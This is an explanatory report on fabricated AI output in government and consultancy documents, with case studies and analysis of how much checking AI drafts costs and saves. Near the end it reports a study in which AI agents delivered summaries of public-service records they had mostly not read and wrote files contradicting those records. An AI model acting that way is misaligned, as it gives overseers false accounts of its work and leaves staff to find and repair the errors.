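TechCentral reports that two South African departments suspended staff in less than a week over invented references in documents the cabinet had approved. The first was the Department of Home Affairs. Legalbrief's *Officials suspended over AI hallucinations in policy paper* (2026) describes a white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugees in which much of the reference list was impossible to verify or plainly fictitious, as News24 had also found.

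A third South African case is closer to a caseworker's job because it concerned a decision about individuals. In August 2026, a commissioner at the country's labour dispute body allowed six former Post Office employees to pursue claims of unfair dismissal. Broughton (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that the commissioner relied partly on a judgment that did not exist. A Labour Court judge said the commissioner appeared to have used AI without checking its accuracy. The court declared the ruling a nullity because the Post Office's insolvency protection barred the claims, so the false citation did not decide the outcome.

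### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the department's system for enforcing the obligations of people on benefits. DEWR published the 237-page report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, then told the media that the report was "full of fabricated references". According to Fortune (2025), the report cited academic papers that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

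The best account of how this happened is a letter to Australia's finance department in which Deloitte (2025) describes two uses of AI. The first was a tool based on ChatGPT that helped to analyse the system's computer code, which DEWR had assessed and approved. The errors came from the second, when Deloitte's team had finished the review and used ChatGPT and an in-house assistant for what Deloitte calls "publishing related tasks". They had the AI shorten a summary of a court case, and they asked it to complete their source list and draft citations and format them in the right style.

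Asking a model to "complete" citations while formatting them can lead it to invent missing titles, years and page numbers. The in-house assistant also ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which were old models by then. A newer model might have made fewer mistakes, but the team would still have had to check its output.

Deloitte had trained its staff to review AI output against source materials, and they did review it. According to the letter, the review "corrected some errors" but missed others; there is no explanation of how the reviewers worked. The team had typed in its own source list, so even someone who knew nothing about welfare law could have compared the finished footnotes with that list line by line and found any source that appeared only in the footnotes.

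DEWR relied on its contractor, Deloitte, and learned of the problem from a journalist at the *Australian Financial Review*. It passed the journalist's questions to Deloitte and demanded an answer the same day. Emails in DEWR's *Documents Released Under FOI* show that the newspaper sent more questions on 27 August, this time about court cases the report cited. A corrected version appeared in early October. Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, CFO Dive reports, or about 22% of the contract's original value.

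A department that pays for an expert review reasonably expects the experts to check their own footnotes, but it still publishes the result on its own website. In this case, the department had examined the risks of using AI in the technical analysis, but the errors came in during typesetting. The easiest remedy is probably for the contractor to supply a link or copy for every source, and for the department to open twenty of them before publishing.

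### A football match that never took place

In November 2025, the English football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without Israeli fans in the stadium. A safety advisory group convened by the city council had decided on 16 October to bar them, mainly on the advice of West Midlands Police. After public criticism, the group met again on 24 October to reconsider and asked the police for a written report.

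The report stated that Maccabi's latest match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but there was no such match. *Letter from HMICFRS to Home Sec re WMP* (Cooke, 2026) gives the police inspectorate's findings. A member of the force told inspectors that the match came from a Microsoft Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination".

The imaginary match first appeared eight days after the group had decided on the ban, so it did not cause the decision. But the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by British MPs, found that an earlier police letter to the group, sent on 10 October, contained questionable claims about disorder at Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam. Some of those claims also came from an AI search.

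Many of the errors probably had nothing to do with AI. The report stated that 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed, a figure the chief constable later called a "professional assumption", but Dutch commanders told the inspectors it was 1,200. An officer had also thrown away the handwritten notes of a video call with the Dutch police. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessments, so the force did little to question false claims that made the fans look dangerous.

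Checking the match against a list of West Ham's fixtures would have taken a minute. The Amsterdam claims needed more work, but the force had already assessed the official Dutch reports. In its own report, the force accused Maccabi fans of "throwing innocent members of the public into the river". The Dutch reports describe one person in a canal, a Maccabi supporter whom members of a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown in.

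The force had a unit for validating intelligence, but some of the material bypassed it, and the commander in charge of intelligence did not help prepare the report. Senior officers approved the report anyway. The advisory group then accepted it, although the MPs point out that the events in Amsterdam were on the public record.

Few of the force's leaders knew AI was involved. Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, told the MPs in December that the false match came from "social media scraping". On 6 January he told them the force did not use AI and that someone had found the match through Google. He corrected this in writing six days later. The MPs accepted that nobody had told him in time, because the use of Copilot was unauthorised and staff did not disclose it at first. But they faulted him for not finding out between the two hearings, since he had been asked about AI at the first.

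Guildford retired in January. The police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC, 2026), is investigating him, along with a senior officer and a staff member, for possible gross misconduct. It is also investigating two other officers for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. As of August, the IOPC had made no findings against any of them.

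### Letters from two city halls

Records from two cities in Washington State show how officials review AI text in routine work, when nothing has gone wrong in public. For *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*, Sanford (2025) went through thousands of pages of chat logs, mostly from Bellingham and Everett, and compared some of them with what the cities sent out.

A letter from Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, supported a grant for the Lummi Nation to hire a coordinator for crime victims. Lund's assistant gave ChatGPT the call for applications and asked for a letter with "some facts about violence in native communities". About half the sentences in the final version fully or partly matched the chatbot's. Everett's mayor, Cassie Franklin, sent a member of Congress a letter about police drones. ChatGPT wrote the whole letter from a three-sentence prompt, and Franklin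 couldn't remember whether staff had mentioned that.

Under state guidance, such documents should carry a label, but none of the records Sanford reviewed had one. In July 2024, Everett told its staff to label AI material that was meant for outside readers and related to policy decisions, but they did so inconsistently at best.

Sanford doesn't report any false statement in either letter. Lund described reviewing AI drafts by reading them "top to bottom" and perhaps changing a word or two to keep them in the mayor's own voice. That is a sensible way to check tone, but it would not expose a wrong statistic, and the assistant had asked ChatGPT for statistics about violence.

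Lower-ranking staff often did better, noticing when ChatGPT made up a state law, a financial document and passenger figures for Bellingham's airport. In Everett, it described 29 public comments on a city plan as worried about rapid growth, but a staff member who had looked at the comments objected that they mostly supported more housing. Another employee told it that factual accuracy was paramount, caught it making unsupported claims anyway, and replied, "Do not hallucinate." That instruction doesn't replace checking, but the employee was also checking the output, and the plan Everett eventually published doesn't appear to contain factual errors.

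### Where the checks failed

| Document | Who reviewed it | How the review fell short | What would have worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| South African AI policy | Department, minister and cabinet | Nobody looked up the references | Looking up a sample of 20, then the rest |
| South African labour ruling | No second reviewer is known | The commissioner apparently trusted the citation | Opening the judgment |
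| Deloitte's report | Deloitte's team | The team missed some errors, and DEWR trusted the contractor | Comparing the footnotes with the source list |
| West Midlands Police report | Senior officers and the advisory group | Material bypassed the intelligence unit, and staff hid the AI use | Checking a fixture list and the Dutch reports |
| Bellingham's grant letter | The mayor | The mayor read for voice (no error is known) | Looking up the facts about violence |

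A reader who checked only whether the text made sense would probably have missed all of the false statements, because a football match in November and a law book with a serious title are both plausible. The Copilot summary that the social worker caught was implausible.

Reviewers could have caught almost all of these errors by comparing the text with its sources, without redoing the work. An invented source is easier to deal with than most AI errors because the reviewer doesn't have to interpret anything. If the reviewer can't find the source in the catalogue, on the court's website or in the journal, the author has to produce the document or delete the sentence.

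Sign-off by more senior people added very little. When asked about AI text in Everett's city plan, Franklin was unconcerned because "it goes through so many people". The South African policy and the police report also went through many people and still contained errors. Each person who approves a document may assume that somebody closer to it has opened the sources, and that assumption looks safer with every signature. Giving one named person a list of the references to check would have helped more than another senior signature.

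### Whether disclosure would have helped

Malatsi complained mainly that nobody had told him about the AI. He suggested that the failure to disclose the AI use, rather than the use itself, had turned a drafting mistake into a credibility problem. The police inspectorate's final report similarly recommends that members of safety advisory groups declare their use of AI and that a person always verify the material, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026).

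A reviewer with limited time would benefit from knowing which paragraphs came from a chatbot. If the police staff member had written "from Copilot, not confirmed" beside the West Ham match, a colleague might have looked it up.

Reviewers can look up a reference without knowing who or what wrote it, and people also make citation errors. A disclosure rule works only if staff follow it, and the Washington records suggest that they often don't. Malatsi acknowledged this problem when he said that the department needed its own means of verification for cases in which people don't disclose. Labels also become less useful as AI use spreads, because if nearly every draft has one, reviewers can't use them to decide where to look.

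Penalties can make staff less likely to disclose AI use. Police Professional reports that West Midlands Police has since barred AI from similar intelligence work. The ban may reduce AI errors, but the use of Copilot was already unauthorised, which is one reason a member of staff might not disclose it. South Africa's communications department took a better approach by treating the failure to disclose AI use and to verify sources as misconduct, but not AI use itself.

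### What an official has at stake

These cases show what an official personally risks by skipping a ten-minute check. Deloitte lost less than a quarter of its fee. The two South African officials lost their posts at least temporarily, and the police staff member faces an investigation that could lead to disciplinary proceedings. Junior and mid-level staff did much of the drafting, and some are now answering for documents that ministers and senior officers approved.

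The errors also harm the public. South Africa has gone without the policy for most of a year, and the MPs found that the police had damaged their relations with Birmingham's Jewish community, though mostly by failing to consult it before the ban.

These cases support looking up every source more than rereading every sentence. An official who reads each AI draft three times for tone and logic will lose a lot of time and could still cite a book that doesn't exist in the published version.

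### The failures that nobody finds

No one can calculate an error rate from these five cases, because they include only discovered failures. Nobody has counted how many official documents staff drafted with AI in the same period, or how many of those were checked properly. The cases could be most of the serious failures or a tiny fraction of them.

The errors that come to light are also unrepresentative. Outsiders found most of these because the documents were public and the sources were easy to look up. If a summary of a care file leaves out a fall recorded on page 61, no journalist will notice, because the file is confidential. News value also affects which errors are found. An AI policy containing AI hallucinations is especially newsworthy, and a news site that has found one such document has good reason to look for more.

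Successful checks are just as hard to count. Reporters had to ask for the chat logs before the public learned that staff in Everett and Bellingham had caught laws and figures a chatbot had invented.

An audit office could estimate how often official reports cite sources that don't exist by picking a few hundred published reports at random and looking up every reference. It should include reports from before 2022, when officials had no chatbots, because some of those will cite nonexistent sources too.

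## When checking cancels the time saved

Spending six hours looking up 67 references is worthwhile for a national policy. Most official writing matters less, and an office that checked every email as thoroughly would spend more time checking than AI had saved.

### The calculation

Let M be the minutes an official takes to do a task by hand, P the minutes spent prompting, and C the minutes spent checking. Let e be the share of AI drafts that contain an error, d the share of those errors that the official catches, and R the minutes it takes to repair one. Then:

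Net time saved per draft = M − (P + C + e·d·R)

The official spends P and C on every draft, but R only on drafts where they find an error. The share of drafts that go out with an error is e(1 − d).

Suppose, using invented figures, that a task takes 60 minutes by hand and 5 minutes to prompt, one draft in ten has an error, and a repair takes 30 minutes.

| Check | Errors caught | Minutes saved per draft | Faulty drafts sent out per 100 |
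|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 55 | 10 |
| 20 minutes | 80% | 32.6 | 2 |
| 50 minutes | 100% | 2 | 0 |

The 20-minute check saves 32.6 minutes (60 − (5 + 20 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 30)). The 50-minute check catches every error but saves only two minutes compared with doing the task by hand.

Over 100 drafts, the longer check takes 51 more hours of staff time than the shorter one and catches two more errors. It is worthwhile only if a missed error causes a loss worth more than about 25.5 hours of staff time. The 20-minute check is better than no check if a missed error causes a loss worth more than about 4.7 hours.

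Nobody will lose 4.7 hours to a clumsy sentence in an internal note. If the council wrongly ends an 84-year-old woman's night visits, its staff could easily spend more than 25.5 hours on complaints, an appeal and a new assessment. The harm to the woman is harder to express in staff hours, and the council doesn't bear it, so a council that counts only its own time will check too little.

The formula weights all errors equally and assumes that work done without AI has none. If one in 50 drafts written without AI also goes out with a mistake, the 20-minute check already matches the office's old error rate. The 50-minute check would give the public better work than before, which may be worth the extra time, but it would be unfair to make that a condition for using AI.

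### Why an email saves time and a case summary may not

An official who asks a chatbot to draft an email usually knows what the email should say, so checking it takes little time. Suppose writing the email by hand takes ten minutes, while prompting the chatbot takes one minute, reading the draft takes two, and repairing an error takes another two. With the same error and detection rates as in the 20-minute check, the official saves almost seven minutes.

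Most of the work in summarising evidence for a decision is reading. Suppose a caseworker needs 75 minutes to read an 80-page file and 15 to write the summary. An AI assistant can write the summary, but the caseworker still has to read the file to be sure nothing was left out, so the assistant can save at most 15 minutes. If prompting takes five minutes, comparing the summary with the file takes another five, and corrections take three on average, the caseworker saves two minutes.

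The assistant can save much more time only if the caseworker reads less of the file. This may be the right choice for some files, but the office should admit that it is accepting a higher risk of omissions. The Copilot trials mostly reported average savings across many kinds of work, so an office can't assume that it will save as much time on case summaries as on emails.

A lower error rate doesn't help much if the official still has to read everything. If errors fall from one draft in 10 to one in 100 but the check still takes 50 minutes, the saving rises only from 2 minutes to 4.7, because the official spends less time only on repairs.

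The larger benefit of a more accurate model is that the office can justify a shorter check. At one error in 100 drafts, the 50-minute check is better than the 20-minute one only if a missed error leads to a loss of more than about 250 hours. An office that buys a better model without changing its checking rule gets more accurate drafts but saves hardly any more time.

### Making each check faster

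Linking each statement in a summary to the passage that supports it can shorten the check. Dalerci and colleagues describe software that marks the relevant passages in the original document so that a user can verify a claim "at a glance". If a one-page summary has 20 statements and each link takes 20 seconds to follow, a caseworker can check them all in under seven minutes.

Dalerci and colleagues don't test this feature. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people who checked an AI system's sources became better at judging when to rely on its answers, although some still relied on wrong ones. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight Americans who used chatbots at least weekly. The interviewees liked designs that displayed an excerpt from the source because this made checking easier. But one said they would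 probably skip the "extra work" in a rush, and another said a link made it seem that the AI had done research.

Links from a summary to the source file help only if people open them and read critically. In an earlier experiment, dermatologists were more likely to accept a wrong answer when they thought a citation supported it. Links also don't help people find omissions, because each link starts from something the summary includes.

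Software can also check some facts without a person. *Governed Sovereign RAG for Public Administration* (Cruz Degante, 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about 1,143 procedures on the website of the Mexican state of Tlaxcala. When its language model writes an answer, a separate program looks for every amount of money in the official record that the model worked from. This check follows fixed rules, so persuasive wording doesn't affect it. If an amount isn't in the record, the program replaces the whole answer with a standard text built from the record.

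Cruz Degante, who also designed the system, planted wrong amounts in 40 answers. The program caught all of them and raised no false alarms on 40 clean answers. During eight weeks of public use, the language model wrote 40 answers, and two analysts who had not helped develop the system found no invented amounts in them. The program had not needed to replace any of these answers, so the live results show that the model copied amounts well, but only the planted errors tested whether the program catches mistakes.

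Cruz Degante sets out the check's limits. If a record lists several fees, the program will accept an answer that gives the amount of one fee for another. The assistant may also retrieve an outdated record or the wrong one. In another audit, two of 40 answers drew on the wrong record. A similar program could quickly compare the doses and dates in a care summary with the file, but it would probably accept "twice a week" in place of "twice a month" if "twice a week" appeared anywhere else in the file.

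Most of the system's safety comes from using the language model less. It handled 340 of the 380 questions people asked (89%) without letting the model write freely, mostly by showing an official record or asking the person to choose between procedures. This approach suits fees and opening hours, which are the same for everyone, but it can't produce a care assessment. It can also take up the public's time. When the system asked 30 people to clarify an unclear question, 16 did not reply.

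### Better sources and confidence labels

An office can also try to prevent errors by restricting which sources the AI uses. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, tested this on a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. They prepared 287 questions before Iceland's referendum on resuming membership talks. A model answered each question twice, once from about 670 articles by the service's experts and once by searching the web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers.

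| | Expert articles | Open web search |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations in which the answer addressed the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviewed answers with at least one source flagged | 6% | 35% |
| Grounds for flagging a source | Outdated | Untrustworthy or irrelevant |

The flagging rates aren't directly comparable, because the reviewers judged the two kinds of source by different criteria. The rate for web pages is still a problem by itself. Reviewers often objected that a page was partisan, an opinion piece, or a second-hand report when the original was available.

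An official who relies on web search has to check both whether each source is trustworthy and whether it supports the answer. This takes time, because the web answers cited almost six sources on average. Reading the answer alone is not enough, because answers with flagged sources addressed the question and read about as well as the others. With a vetted collection, experts assess each source once for all officials.

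The vetted articles were safer partly because the model usually flagged questions they didn't cover. But unanswered questions reduce the time saved. In the illustration with the 20-minute check, a tool that answered only half the questions would save an average of about 14 minutes instead of 32.6, because the official would do the other half by hand after five wasted minutes of prompting on each.

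The gaps in this collection were unusually large because nobody had updated it since 2013. An office with a current handbook would probably do better, but it would have to keep paying someone to maintain it. Einarsson and colleagues also tried a cheaper option, listing trusted websites in the web-search model's instructions, but this raised the share of citations to those sites only from 12% to 21%. An office that wants to exclude unreliable sites should therefore have the software block them.

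A third approach is to have the chatbot indicate how reliable each answer is, so that officials can concentrate on the doubtful ones. Suppose a label marks 20 of 100 drafts as doubtful, and these include eight of the ten with errors. An official who gives those 20 the 50-minute check and sends the rest unread saves an average of 42.6 minutes per draft and lets two errors through. Giving every draft the 20-minute check lets through the same number of errors but saves ten minutes less per draft. If the label were no better than chance, however, eight errors would go out.

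Warren and colleagues tested how people react to such labels. They showed each of 5,151 American chatbot users a screenshot of one answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose five times too high. Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5 before learning whether it was correct. Correct answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63.

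Among participants who saw a confidence indicator, the average rating was 3.77 for high confidence and 3.62 for low. The indicator affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was true. The researchers showed high and low confidence on both right and wrong answers, so the experiment can't show how much a reliable label would help. It also measured only opinions and didn't track whether people went on to check. But it suggests that people respond only weakly to a warning and can't make up for a misleading label with their own judgement.

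People also interpret such labels differently. Some interviewees took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already "double-checked", so they wouldn't need to. An official who believed this would not check high-confidence drafts, so mistakes in them could get through.

The Portuguese funding system had a better basis for its flags because it compared an applicant's form with the invoice. An official can open both documents and see why they differ, but has nothing to inspect when a system gives only a figure such as "85% confident".

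### Checking fewer drafts

An office can measure e(1 − d), the share of texts that go out wrong, by thoroughly checking a random sample of finished texts (dip sampling). If staff also check a sample of drafts before the caseworker corrects them, the office can estimate e and d separately and use its own figures in the formula instead of the invented ones.

The evidence for dip sampling is statistical rather than experimental, and a small sample can miss a substantial error rate. Cruz Degante found no invented amounts in 40 answers, but notes that this result is consistent with a true rate as high as 8.8%. By the same calculation, an office would need about 370 texts without an error to rule out a rate above 1%. At 50 minutes each, checking them would take about 308 hours. Averaged over 10,000 texts a year, that is less than two minutes per text, but a small team that produces 400 a year might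 as well check them all.

The sample has to be random, and the reviewer has to compare each text with its source and look for omissions. Otherwise the office measures only the errors that are easy to see. The office also needs a new sample when the supplier changes the model or staff start using the model for a different task.

Dip sampling doesn't protect the people whose texts fall outside the sample. In the example, the office would check 370 texts and leave 9,630 unsampled. The Home Office's sampling of asylum summaries has the same weakness. An office can use sampling to find out whether its everyday check is good enough, but sampling can't replace that check where one error could make someone lose their care or their asylum claim.

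An office can keep most of the time saved by short checks if it reserves full checks for high-stakes uses. Suppose 20 of 100 drafts support decisions about people and get the full 50-minute check, while the other 80 get the 20-minute one. The office saves an average of about 26 minutes per draft and lets through 1.6 errors per 100 drafts, all of them in less important texts.

No trial has shown that officials correctly sort the texts that need a full check from those that don't. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, and 39% said they double-checked answers because the subject was important or high-stakes. In their separate experiment, people rated the medical answers only slightly less accurate than the others. Officials may behave differently from the public, but these results are a reason for an office to write down which texts need a full check.

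The classification can still go wrong when staff later use a text for a different purpose. A caseworker may ask for a quick summary of phone calls for a colleague who is taking over a case, and check it lightly because the stakes are low. Six months later, the colleague may use it as evidence for reducing someone's care. An office can lower this risk by marking such notes as unchecked and requiring staff to go back to the source before using them in a decision.

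### Whether better models remove the need

Dalerci and colleagues argue that a model that often hallucinates creates a "high verification burden" that reduces the time saved, even if the software links every claim to its source. The simplest way to reduce errors is to choose a more reliable model. They tested 39 models for the German public sector and measured faithfulness, the share of claims in a model's answer that the supplied text supports. The models' average scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.83. Models with more than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) all scored between 0.77 and 0.83, while small ones varied widely.

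These scores can help an office avoid a bad model, but they aren't error rates. Another AI model did the scoring and often marked down correct paraphrases, so 0.83 doesn't mean that 17% of claims were false. Many of the models are also old. Scores for questions about the full text of a law averaged 0.54, the lowest, compared with 0.76 on the two sets of shorter texts. Part of that gap may come from the test, because Dalerci and colleagues took the questions from ministry websites and some answers may not be in the law.

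Faithfulness also doesn't measure omissions. A summary that leaves out the woman's fall could score a perfect 1, because the file supports every claim in the summary.

Offices are also starting to use agents, AI systems that open files and carry out several steps on their own. In *Read and Ignore* (2026), Kozachek and Srivastava gave ten models access to fictional records from four kinds of public service, such as a city budget and a hospital's staffing plan. Across 2,400 runs, they varied the instructions from "Do what you want" to a request for a short summary of the files. When asked for the summary, the agents produced something in 86% of runs but read the main records in only half. A summary therefore doesn't prove that the agent opened the documents it describes.

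With vaguer instructions, most agents read the records and did nothing useful. Only 1.4% of these runs ended with a file that contradicted the records, but the rate was 13% for Claude Sonnet 4, one of the more productive models. In a later test, the researchers told agents to "see what needs doing". Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on a real problem in the records, such as an overdue review, in 87% of runs, but in 35% of runs it also wrote at least one file that contradicted the records.

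Kozachek and Srivastava point out that each kind of failure returns work to staff. If the agent does nothing, somebody has to notice and do the task. If it writes a report with a wrong budget figure, somebody has to compare the report with the records. A more active agent can save more work but also create more to check. The researchers' university chose a model that wrote few files, partly because none of those files contradicted the records. That made sense for an assistant that advises applicants, but a model that rarely acts won't save much time.

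Most of these models were small or about a year old, and current ones would probably do better. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, covers the newest. Its 544 questions set tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following a simple rule about letters. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each variant in a group four times. The five models averaged 86%, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

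The consistency figure matters to an office because staff make the same kind of request repeatedly. A manager who tries an assistant on one letter and gets a perfect result has learned little about the next 15. Asking the same question again won't reveal every mistake either, because about half of the shortfall across the 18 models in the main comparison came from questions that a model got wrong every time.

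The exam overstates how often models fail in ordinary work because, while building it, Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. On text alone, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the consistency measure. A council might reasonably check a typed report less closely than a scanned chart or a handwritten note, which a model has to read as an image.

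The remaining errors are also hard to spot. In 40% of the cases Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. In 8% of wrong answers, the model had accepted a false premise or answered a familiar version of the question and missed a changed detail. This is a risk for officials after a rule changes, because a model may apply the version most common in its training data.

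People make mistakes too. Individuals working without tools got 91% of the exam's original questions right, even after the researchers had dropped the questions that fewer than three of four people could answer. If a model makes fewer errors than the staff who check it, they will sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one. For simple, low-stakes text, that is a good reason to check a sample of drafts instead of reading every one.

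Reviewers will probably also become less alert as errors become rarer, but this doesn't cancel the benefit of a better model. Suppose errors fall from 10 in 100 drafts to 1 in 100, and the share that reviewers catch falls from 80% to 40%. Faulty drafts that go out still drop from 2 in 100 to 0.6 in 100.

Even with a better model, a caseworker still has to read enough of the file to answer for the decision.
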